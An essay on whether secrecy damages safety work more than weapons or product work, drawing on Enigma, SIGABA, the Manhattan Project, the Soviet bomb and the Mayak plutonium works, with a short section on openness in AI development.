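# Secrecy and the safety record in cryptography and nuclear engineering

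## What the question is and the terms it needs

Cryptography is the practice of scrambling messages and data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Nuclear engineering is the design and running of reactors, and in its first years it was hard to distinguish from bomb-making. Governments kept much of both fields secret for decades and still keep parts of them secret, and companies added secrets of their own. Some systems developed under this secrecy failed badly. Outsiders broke secret ciphers in phones and entry cards once they got hold of the designs, and in April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test.

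People who argue for openness often draw the general lesson from such failures that secrecy weakens safety work more than it weakens work on weapons or products (the asymmetry claim). Safety work means finding and removing the ways a system can fail or do harm. In cryptography, this is largely cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, when it is done to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Product work means making a thing function and getting it used, whether the thing is a bomb, a power station or a phone network. Because the claim is a comparison, proof that secrecy damaged safety work does not establish it if the same secrecy did just as much damage to product work.

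### Why it might be true

A builder learns at once whether a system works, but finding a hidden flaw may take many people. In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1997) illustrates this with a word processor, whose maker knows that printing works if the page prints. A safe that opens to the right combination may also open to a safecracker. No test can prove that a system is free of flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one.

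In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier called security engineering similar in many ways to safety engineering, and the similarity extends to reactors. Ten years of steady output prove that a reactor can make power, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a state it has never been in. But disclosure is riskier for ciphers than for reactors. A reactor usually fails by accident, so an engineer who publishes a flaw in it mostly informs people who want to fix it. Publishing a flaw in a cipher also informs thieves, and Schneier warned that thousands could exploit a weakness once someone had described it on the Internet.

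Schneier thought hiding failures did more harm than publishing them. After an air crash, investigators publish what they find and the whole industry learns from it. A bank that loses money to an electronic break-in usually fixes the flaw quietly to avoid frightening its customers. Schneier gave no figures for this, and breaches that banks cover up are hard to count.

In nuclear engineering, the best-known critic of secrecy was Andrei Sakharov, who worked on Soviet nuclear weapons and later became a dissident. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2026), he argued through the 1970s and 1980s that secrecy was itself a danger. The organisations behind the Chernobyl type of reactor also worked on weapons, and they applied the secrecy rules from that work to the reactors. Soviet authorities classified even technical information about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

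The same argument now appears in debates about artificial intelligence. In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which concerns AI that matches the best people at every cognitive task. If a company builds such a system in secret, Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be checking its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. He guesses that openness would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they would race about as hard anyway.

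### What would count against it

Many people with experience of secret programmes say that secrecy harmed the weapons too. Arvin Quist collects their testimony in *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for officials who classify documents for the US Department of Energy. A 1946 report on American wartime science observed that enemy scientists often found the same techniques independently, and that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage". Quist also reports the view that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after a 1946 decision to release wartime results. *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness*, a 1999 American Physical Society article, credits open criticism of mistakes with part of the country's success in defence technology.

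Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineer who had run a research laboratory, proposed a mechanism in *The Weapon of Openness*. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing the powerful, but some errors are "cherished" because someone's budget or reputation depends on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in meetings and journals. Inside a secret project, the same dispute becomes a political fight, which the stronger party wins whatever the evidence. This mechanism isn't specific to safety, so if Kantrowitz is right, secrecy protects mistakes in a warhead as well as in its safety catch, and the asymmetry shrinks or vanishes.

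Most of this testimony comes from scientists, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness. He also allowed an exception for new organisations in an emergency, which can keep secrets for a while before people learn to abuse secrecy. A wartime bomb project that succeeded in secret would therefore not refute him, and we could infer little from its success about the same laboratories ten years later.

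In AI, openness may even help product development more than safety research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates progress in safety from progress in capability and from "integration", roughly the work of building models into useful applications, and concludes that integration gains most when developers release their models openly. Safety research also gains, since too little access to the largest models often holds it back, but the gain depends on the kind of research: alignment work needs fuller access than testing a model's abilities does. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish some of their safety research while keeping their performance research private. Where secrecy is selective in this way, the asymmetry claim may not apply.

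A secret programme with a good safety record would be stronger evidence against the claim than any testimony. Independent review means examination by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. Secret programmes can have it, since reviewers can hold security clearances and publish nothing. Secret programmes with good safety records are easy to overlook because a reactor that never had an accident or a cipher that nobody broke leaves historians little to write about, so the famous cases tend to be failures.

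A failure also does not support the claim if it had some other cause. The Sakharov Foundation, which opposes secrecy, attributes Chernobyl to defective design, deficient safety analysis, disregard for operating procedures, the priority of power production over safety, and the lack of independent oversight. Secrecy may have contributed to several of these, but it did not create the pressure to produce electricity.

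### How information fails to travel

State classification is the most formal way of withholding information. A government declares information secret in the name of national security and can punish those who reveal it. The practice is fairly new in science, and Quist finds almost no American restrictions on scientific exchange before 1940, apart from a small amount of military research. A 1982 presidential order forbade officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error. Kantrowitz read the prohibition as a list of what secrecy lets people get away with.

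Compartmentalisation means telling each person within a secret project only what their own task requires, even when everyone involved is trusted. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly scientific colloquia there, an exception made for senior scientists. The usual effect, according to Quist, is that a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with a colleague in the same organisation who holds an equal clearance but has no "need to know".

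Trade secrecy is the withholding of information by companies for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that developers sometimes need to protect their intellectual property, but adds that low transparency makes AI systems harder for independent researchers to study. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that overseers need evaluation results and incident reports, but that this safety information can itself be a trade secret because developers want to protect their investment in evaluation methods.

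Restricted sharing lies between secrecy and publication, and means giving information to a defined group but not to the public. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing their results on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany, but kept sending them to one another. The nuclear industry shares operating experience in a similar way. Operating experience is the lessons from running plants, especially from faults and near-accidents. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), by ESReDA, a European association of safety analysts, mentions several databases that the industry keeps for this purpose through the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

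Finally, people may not get information even when no rule forbids sharing it and nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls this "structural secrecy". She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets on earlier flights and had each time judged the risk acceptable. Before every launch, NASA held formal reviews in which outsiders challenged the engineers' analyses. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only what the engineers showed them. Short summaries left out information, and people didn't read the long ones. Vaughan expected to find misconduct in the record but concluded that the managers had broken no rules.

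ESReDA adds more ordinary reasons. Staff do not report incidents because they fear blame, a bonus depends on an accident-free record, or earlier reports led to nothing. From outside, this silence looks much like secrecy, but lifting a secrecy rule would not end it.

### Ciphers

A cipher has two parts. The algorithm is the scrambling procedure, which stays the same from one message to the next. The key is a secret value that sets up the procedure in a particular way. *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (Schneier, 1998) compares the algorithm to a front-door lock with four pins, each of which can sit in any of ten positions, so that 10,000 different keys are possible. A burglar may know how the lock works and still lack the key. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates to 1883, requires a cipher to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

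A digital key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tries a billion keys a second can test them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 37 minutes for a 41-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

Key length sets only an upper limit on security. A flaw in the algorithm, or in the way the system picks its keys, may let an attacker skip most of the search. If a faulty random-number generator can produce only a million different 128-bit keys, the cipher is about as strong as one with a 20-bit key. Netscape, an early web browser, had a similar flaw. Users don't notice this kind of flaw because messages still encrypt and decrypt correctly.

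### Reactors

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases heat and two or three new neutrons, which can cause more fissions in a chain reaction. Engineers write *k* for the average number of fissions that each fission leads to, and define reactivity as (*k* − 1)/*k*. When *k* is 1, reactivity is zero and power is constant. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Under one per cent of the neutrons appear seconds or minutes late. As long as the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, power changes slowly enough for operators and machinery to control it.

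The coolant, usually water, carries heat away to make steam for the turbines. A moderator slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. In most reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, but the RBMK, the Soviet type at Chernobyl, uses graphite. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which all the rods go in. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes how these parts are arranged in the RBMK, including a fault that could make the rods add reactivity when they first moved in a scram.

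After a scram stops the chain reaction, the fuel still produces heat because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and go on decaying. This heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent a day later. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil off more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If cooling stops, the water boils away and the fuel overheats and melts. This happened at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, in both cases after the control rods had gone in.

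### Three questions for each case

The word "secret" is too broad unless we specify what was withheld and from whom. A flaw that every plant operator knows about but the public does not is much less dangerous than one that the designers keep from the operators. Secrecy also does not always shut out the intended people. The AI Futures Project essay points out that the Manhattan Project was kept from Congress but failed to stay secret from the Soviet Union.

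The comparison in the asymmetry claim depends on what happened to the weapon or product over the same period, which accounts of accidents tend to leave out. There is no common unit for a late bomb and a melted core, so the comparison will often be rough. It can still distinguish a programme whose product did well while safety declined from one in which both went badly.

We can't test directly whether disclosure would have changed the outcome, but there is evidence to look for. Some people usually did have the information, and what they did with it is a fair guide to what others might have done. The outsiders who would have received it also needed the skill to see the problem and the standing to force a repair. *Challenger* is a warning here, because the engineers already had the data on booster damage and temperature, but none of them thought to chart it for all the launches. After the accident,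 two investigators who were not engineers compared the two across all the launches and found a clear link between damage and cold. Vaughan believes that such a chart would have stopped the launch.

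## Cipher machines and Kerckhoffs's rule, 1883 to 1945

Kerckhoffs's principle began as a complaint about the French army. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs described a ciphered dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought an experienced codebreaker could break some of the systems that French professors recommended for war in less than an hour. He blamed the weakness of these systems partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking, which let authors make whatever claims they liked about their ciphers.

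He set six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share for years:

1. It is unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It does not depend on secrecy, and no harm follows if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. Users can remember the key without notes and change it at will.
4. It works over the telegraph.
5. One person can carry and operate it.
6. It is easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

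Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the second requirement to mean secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries or apparatus, not of the key. If every officer who needed a cipher had a copy of the apparatus, the enemy might capture one in any battle, even if every clerk was honest. Replacing a key takes a message or a new sheet of paper, but replacing a dictionary or machine across an army takes months. Kerckhoffs did not think changing keys was enough, since on a long campaign the change might not come in time. He also noted that the need for secrecy in effect restricted ciphers to commanders-in-chief. So his argument was partly practical, because a cipher that few people could be trusted with was not much use to an army.

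Kerckhoffs's rule requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so an army can follow the rule and still keep its cipher secret. Kerckhoffs himself wanted more openness. He urged the ministry to adopt only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked, and he wanted officers to learn codebreaking so that they would stop making blunders. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule more briefly, telling designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, lists "Shannon's maxim" as another name for the same rule.

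### Enigma

The German armed forces followed this rule, at least on paper. A German firm had sold the Enigma cipher machine to businesses in the 1920s, so its general design was no secret. The navy adopted it in 1926 and the army soon after, and both modified it. Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the navy's codebreaking service, wrote in 1970 that the navy had taken every necessary measure in case the enemy captured a machine.

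Enigma looked like a typewriter with lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, wheels whose internal wiring replaced each letter with another. A reflector sent the current back by a different path, and a lamp showed the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keystroke and the other two moved much less often. The key was the choice and order of the rotors, their starting positions and the plugboard connections.

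An Enigma machine with three rotors chosen from five and ten plugboard cables had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, as many as a 67-bit key. But nearly all of these came from the plugboard, and the rotors had only about a million arrangements. Because the plugboard did not change during a message, a codebreaker who could guess a phrase in the text could test one rotor arrangement and rule out almost all the wrong plugboard settings with it. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, built machines called bombes to do this, following a Polish idea. *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (Ratcliff, 2003) traces German confidence in the machine to the large number of possible settings.

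### The German inquiries

According to Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, the German army had no unit devoted solely to the security of its own communications until the autumn of 1939. After conquering Poland, the Germans found signs that the Poles had been reading Enigma. The new unit assigned three recruits to investigate. Two came from insurance companies, and none of the three seems to have had any codebreaking experience.

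They soon found a serious flaw. Each operator chose a three-letter starting position for his message and enciphered it twice at the beginning, so the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. About eight years earlier, the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had noticed this within months of starting work on Enigma and had used it to work out the wiring of the rotors. The army stopped enciphering the position twice on 1 May 1940. The air force continued the practice on one cipher until the Norwegian campaign ended in June, and the navy continued it in several cases until mid-1944.

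The inquiry found a real weakness but reached the wrong conclusion. Meyer describes the reasoning in *Der Fall WICHER*, a 1975 article that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret until 2007. The investigators thought that exploiting the flaw would have taken a special machine or a long run on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large. The Poles had in fact built such a machine. After correcting the flaw, the investigators had no further doubts.

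Few people saw the evidence. The captured papers went to an army officer named Kempe, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the chief codebreaker at the armed forces high command. Kempe told Fenner that Enigma had clearly been broken but never showed him the documents, and even after the war Fenner would not state it as a fact. Meyer thinks the navy never learned of the Polish decrypts, although he also records that naval representatives attended some later interrogations of Polish prisoners. In August 1943, an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. A 1940 secrecy directive from Hitler, which Meyer says was "intended to keep knowledge from those who needed it", kept this report from the high command's cipher bureau.

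Compartmentalisation within the Polish cipher bureau protected the Allies. In 1943 or 1944, two of its officers in a Hamburg prison camp volunteered that the bureau had read Enigma for years before the war. As section heads, they knew the result but not the method. The Germans concluded that someone had read some traffic long ago and that there was no present danger.

The German navy's own reviews were no better. Mulligan (1985), in *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*, examined one from that month that found no problems. In early August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat meeting point at sea. The naval staff considered that their cipher might be broken but preferred to blame radar and treason. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, found that the naval investigators used flawed methods and would not take fairly obvious signs seriously. In fairness,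 the Allies worked hard to mislead them. Allied commanders could act on a decrypted message only if they had a second source as a cover story, and Allied radar was good enough to make it a plausible explanation.

Because the German navy suspected theft and betrayal, it protected its keys with codewords known only to an officer on each U-boat, and later with separate settings for each boat. Some of its changes to the machine did hurt the Allies. A fourth rotor, introduced in February 1942, kept Bletchley Park from reading the main U-boat cipher until December.

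The German navy learned that Enigma was vulnerable only after July 1944, when it assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to attack the machine. Frowein, who said he started with no knowledge of Enigma, found within six months an attack that needed only 25 letters of guessed text. The navy gave him a medal and ordered new rotors, but the order came too late to matter.

Historians disagree about how confident the Germans were in Enigma. Rebecca Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), the main study, describes a stubborn belief in the machine's security that outlasted the war. Bonatz still held it in 1970, partly because he was sure the Allies would have boasted of breaking Enigma. The British government did not admit to breaking it until 1974. Meyer puts more weight on what the Germans did. From late 1942, the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and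 banned sending operational orders by radio. Army analysts recorded in 1944 that naval Enigma procedures were "totally inadequate". Meyer thinks suspicion was widespread by then, but that the Germans never understood how the Allies were reading Enigma, since simple changes would have shut the Allies out. On this reading, the top officials were more confident than the analysts below them, which fits what the analysts told Allied interrogators.

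### SIGABA

The American machine SIGABA was at least as secret as Enigma. Mucklow (2015), in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, an official NSA history, traces it to an attack on an earlier machine. In the 1920s, the US Navy asked the army codebreaker William Friedman to test a rotor machine by the inventor Edward Hebern. Friedman broke it and saw that its weakness was the regular movement of its rotors. A codebreaker who knows when each rotor will turn can treat the rest of the machine as constant and solve it piece by piece. Friedman designed a machine whose rotors moved irregularly, controlled by holes in a paper tape.

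Friedman's assistant Frank Rowlett had to make the tapes and hated it. In about 1934, he thought of using a second set of rotors to control the first. Friedman refused to listen for months. He believed that a machine controlling its own movements broke Kerckhoffs's second requirement, because the keying would be part of the apparatus. Rowlett eventually risked his job during the Depression by threatening to go over Friedman's head to get a hearing. Friedman thought about the idea overnight and was delighted with it the next morning. This was a small example of the problem Kantrowitz described, in which an error survives because a powerful person is attached to it, and correcting it took an unusually stubborn subordinate.

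The finished machine had fifteen rotors in three banks of five. One bank enciphered the message. At each keystroke, currents through the other two banks determined which enciphering rotors moved, so that between one and four of them moved in an irregular pattern. The five enciphering rotors had 11,881,376 positions for each arrangement, against 17,576 for a three-rotor Enigma. The irregular movement mattered more than the number of positions. According to the navy cryptographer Laurance Safford, it ruled out every known analytical attack, even by an enemy who had captured the rotors.

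SIGABA's developers also hid things from one another. Friedman and Rowlett explained the design to the navy in 1935, and the navy seemed unimpressed. Rowlett learned in 1939, from a naval officer's chance remark, that the navy was building his machine, and that his own superior already knew. The secrecy did the design no obvious harm, since the navy had added the third bank of rotors, which the army had not thought of.

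The Americans treated SIGABA's secrecy as an extra layer of protection. They did not show the machine to the British, and they fitted some of those they sent overseas with thermite bombs so that crews could destroy them. But when they wrongly suspected in the last months of the war in Europe that the enemy had obtained one, they made new rotors for all 10,060 machines. The German navy, faced with much stronger evidence, had mostly just changed its keys. After the war, the American services guarded SIGABA even more closely. Their main fear was that other countries would copy it and make their own messages harder to read, an outcome Kerckhoffs had said he would accept. They were less worried that someone who knew the design could read American messages.

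No evidence has emerged that anyone broke SIGABA in service. The German army's codebreakers began to study what were probably SIGABA messages in early 1944, and in September their war diary recorded that they had stopped because the work was unprofitable. But SIGABA never faced an opponent like Bletchley Park. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, notes that the Germans believed machines like SIGABA were unbreakable and put little effort into them. They did not break the British Typex machine either, though it was much closer to Enigma. Erich Hüttenhain, one of their best cryptanalysts, told his captors that they had not tried very hard because Typex resembled Enigma, which they thought nobody could solve. SIGABA's record is good evidence that a secret machine can be sound, but it is partly due to German complacency.

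### Secrecy, compartmentalisation or weak design

Enigma's design was clearly weak. Otto Buggisch, a German army analyst, told his interrogators about five faults, including that the fast rotor moved uniformly, the other two moved too seldom, and users could not rewire the reflector. American assessors thought that correcting any one of them could easily have prevented the Allies from breaking the machine. German engineers had developed corrections, including a rotor with adjustable notches that would have made the movement irregular. It was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure.

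Secrecy from the public explains little of this. Businesses could buy an Enigma in the 1920s, and few people outside governments were then studying how to break such machines. Publishing the military version might have led German academics to study it, but Polish and British codebreakers would have read it too. Germany also had plenty of skilled people with access to the secret design. The insurance men found the double-encipherment flaw and Frowein found his attack without outside help, as soon as they were assigned the work.

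Compartmentalisation did more damage. Walter Fricke, another analyst, said that he and his colleagues had always wanted to work on their own army's messages as if they were foreign ones, but the army never let them see any. They had to judge the cipher without knowing how operators used it. Still, the army's investigators had the captured Polish papers in 1939 and cleared the machine anyway, so sharing the evidence might not have been enough.

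A better explanation is that analysts who found faults could not force anyone to fix them. Buggisch said that until 1942 the army introduced cipher machines without any mathematical check, and that even afterwards it was very hard to get anyone to act on a weakness. When the analysts warned in 1942 that every hand cipher in use was solvable, the army's signals staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with them. Ratcliff likewise blames the organisation more than the technology. The American services had their codebreakers design and test American ciphers, and the Allies set up teams to attack their own traffic. Even so, the Allies were sometimes slow to replace a broken cipher. A US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, records that German codebreakers were reading an Allied naval cipher that the Allies did not replace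 until June 1943.

The German case is mixed evidence for the asymmetry claim. Enigma succeeded as a product. By the start of the war the armed forces, the police and the railways all used versions of it, while checking it had barely begun. That looks like the pattern the claim predicts. But secrecy and rivalry among Germany's six main cipher agencies also hurt their attacks on foreign ciphers, which were their closest equivalent to a weapon. One agency might spend years trying to break a system that another was already reading.

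## Bomb projects and the first reactors, 1942 to 1957

When the US Army took over the American atomic bomb programme in 1942, it extended compartmentalisation to almost everyone. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers cut up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody who saw one piece could guess the whole. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon.

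### Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, from uranium-238, which cannot. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 the product contained, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurement wrong.

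Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, decided that he had to go and watch the workers who were purifying uranium. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but gave way when he insisted. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recounts that Segrè saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They said they would, and nobody there had considered that it might explode until he asked.

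The danger came from the water. A material's critical mass is the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms as Feynman remembered it, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But that figure was for metal, in which neutrons are still moving fast when they cause the next fission. In water, neutrons hit hydrogen nuclei, which are about as heavy as they are, and lose on average half their energy in each collision. After about 18 collisions they are slow, and a slow neutron is several hundred times as likely as a fast one to split a uranium-235 nucleus in its path. This more than makes up for the uranium being spread thinly through the water, so the critical mass can be smaller than it is for metal.

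The European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* gives 46.7 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal and 0.784 kilograms for uranium-235 dissolved in water at the concentration that needs the least uranium, with more water around it. Feynman recalled that the metal took a hundred times as much as the solution. These figures give a ratio of about sixty, or about twenty if the metal has a steel casing to reflect neutrons. A dangerous amount would fit in roughly 15 litres of solution. A chain reaction in it would release a burst of radiation that can kill anyone standing close by, though it would not explode like a bomb, because the liquid heats up, bubbles and expands, which usually stops the reaction.

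At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe quantities of uranium for solutions and Feynman's group did so for dry powder. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. He found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not those stacked on the other side of the same wall. The remedies, adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes apart, were fairly easy.

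The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without telling them why. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel agreed, and Feynman explained how neutrons behave, which was basic knowledge at Los Alamos but new to his audience. Oak Ridge set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant for purified uranium so that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount collect. When Feynman came back to check the blueprints, he could not read them. He pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve, and the engineers discovered that a dangerous amount of uranium could collect if that valve stuck.

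Because of secrecy, the officers knew the critical mass but not that slow neutrons reduce it, so they felt safe. Physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 in 1939, but workers who didn't know what they were purifying had no reason to look it up.

Feynman told this story to entertain an audience about thirty years later, and other Oak Ridge veterans remembered more foresight. Dixon Callihan (1985), in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, wrote that the designers of K-25, the plant that separated uranium as a gas, recognised the hazard early and guarded against it as best they knew how. K-25 set up its own study of critical masses in 1945, and the physicist Louis Slotin then led experiments at Los Alamos in early 1946. Both accounts can be true, because Feynman was describing vats of solution rather than gas. But his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up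 is probably too strong.

Knowing the physics did not guarantee safety. Everyone who handled the material at Los Alamos understood the physics, but Harry Daghlian died in 1945 after dropping a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core, and Louis Slotin died in May 1946 after a screwdriver slipped during an experiment on the same core. Oak Ridge had its first accidental chain reaction in a processing plant in June 1958, when a solution leaked and collected in a drum, injuring several workers but killing none.

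Compartmentalisation also slowed work on the bomb. Young soldiers with engineering ability ran the business machines that calculated how the bomb would explode, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, and they finished nine in the next three months. They were working nine times as fast, though some of the gain must have come from Feynman replacing a supervisor who had been neglecting them, and from running several problems at once. The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the fiercest critics of compartmentalisation, told Congress that without it the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier, but nobody can check that figure. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the policy made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting". The physicist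 James Franck conceded after the war that the secrecy had been necessary, but thought it had wasted talent and time.

The Manhattan Project doesn't fit the asymmetry claim very neatly, since secrecy rules hurt both bomb development and safety work. But people noticed the two kinds of harm in different ways. Wrong measurements held up the bomb, so Segrè got permission to travel, and he came across the safety problem by accident.

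### The Soviet bomb

American secrecy helped alert the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in a university library that Western journals no longer carried articles on fission, and concluded that somebody was building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that spring. In a 1992 working paper, Cochran and Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, traced the project that followed. Igor Kurchatov became director of its laboratory in March 1943 and had about a hundred scientists by the end of 1944. After Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946. Some 70,000 prisoners reportedly built the Mayak works in the southern Urals, where the first reactor to make plutonium in quantity started in June 1948. The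 Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British and then the American project, had begun passing information to the Soviets in 1941. He and the young American physicist Ted Hall separately supplied the plutonium bomb design from Los Alamos, and because their accounts agreed, a deliberate American deception was less likely. The Americans also released a good deal openly. The Smyth Report, a history of the project published days after Hiroshima, described the main ways of making bomb material. According to Shapin, it sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and a Russian translation soon appeared. Historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union a year or two. It would have built a bomb anyway, so American secrecy mostly delayed the Soviet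 program, and by less than Groves hoped.

Kurchatov showed the stolen results to very few colleagues and had others measure the important quantities again as a check. His deputies had good reason to be careful, because they believed they could lose their lives if a test failed.

The hydrogen bomb project had a more formal check. In June 1948 the government set up a group under Igor Tamm, at a different institute, to verify the calculations of Yakov Zeldovich's group. Zeldovich had planned to put a layer of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, inside an ordinary atomic bomb, but the deuterium would have been too cool and not dense enough to burn. Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's group, proposed surrounding it with natural uranium, which would make the deuterium denser where it met the uranium and add energy from fission. The Soviet Union tested such a bomb in 1953. Tamm's group ultimately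 answered to the same leaders as Zeldovich's, so its review was not independent, but scientists working in secrecy and fear were still able to find and correct a serious error in a weapon.

### Mayak

The people who made the plutonium fared much worse. Doses below are in rem, a unit of the biological effect of radiation. About 400 rem received all at once kills roughly half of the people exposed if they are not treated. The American limit for workers today is 5 rem a year.

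| What happened | People affected | Doses | When Soviet officials disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the first reactor and chemical plant, worst from 1949 to 1951 | Plant staff | Average of 93.6 rem at the reactor in 1949 and 113.3 rem at the chemical plant in 1951 | 1990 |
| Liquid waste dumped in the Techa River, mostly from 1949 to 1951 | About 124,000 along the river system, 28,000 of them in villages on the Techa | Averages from 3.5 to 170 rem in 20 of the settlements | Vaguely in 1989, with figures over the next two years |
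| Waste tank explosion, 29 September 1957 | About 270,000 in the contaminated area, of whom just over 10,000 had to leave | About 52 rem on average for the 1,150 worst affected | 1989 |

Managers measured the workers' doses and knew how high they were. In 1951 the average worker at the chemical plant received nearly four times the limit of about 30 rem a year that the ministry had set in 1948. Cochran and Norris concluded that plutonium production came first. They estimated that ten years of average doses would add 14 percentage points to a reactor worker's risk of dying of cancer and 26 points to a chemical worker's. The city was closed to outsiders and missing from maps, and secrecy kept the doses from anyone who might have embarrassed the people in charge.

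Mayak also had the kind of accident that Segrè had feared. Solutions went critical there in March 1953 and April 1957, and the second accident killed an operator.

Mayak put about 2.75 million curies of radioactive waste into the Techa River, and nobody warned the villagers, many of whom drank from it. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) In the summer of 1951 a survey found heavy contamination of the riverbed and flood plain, and that September the plant switched to dumping the waste in Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. Officials moved 7,500 people from the upper river only some years later. A study of 28,100 exposed people later confirmed an increase in leukaemia.

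Disclosure would almost certainly have helped here, because the villagers did not need to understand physics or control the plant to stop drinking the water. Helping them would have meant piping in water from elsewhere, which the authorities eventually did, and it would also have revealed something about the bomb to foreign governments. Each gram of plutonium made in such a reactor comes with about 3 curies of strontium-90 and 3 of caesium-137. The river received about 300,000 curies of each, from which Cochran and Norris calculated that Mayak had extracted about 100 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1951, enough for about sixteen bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

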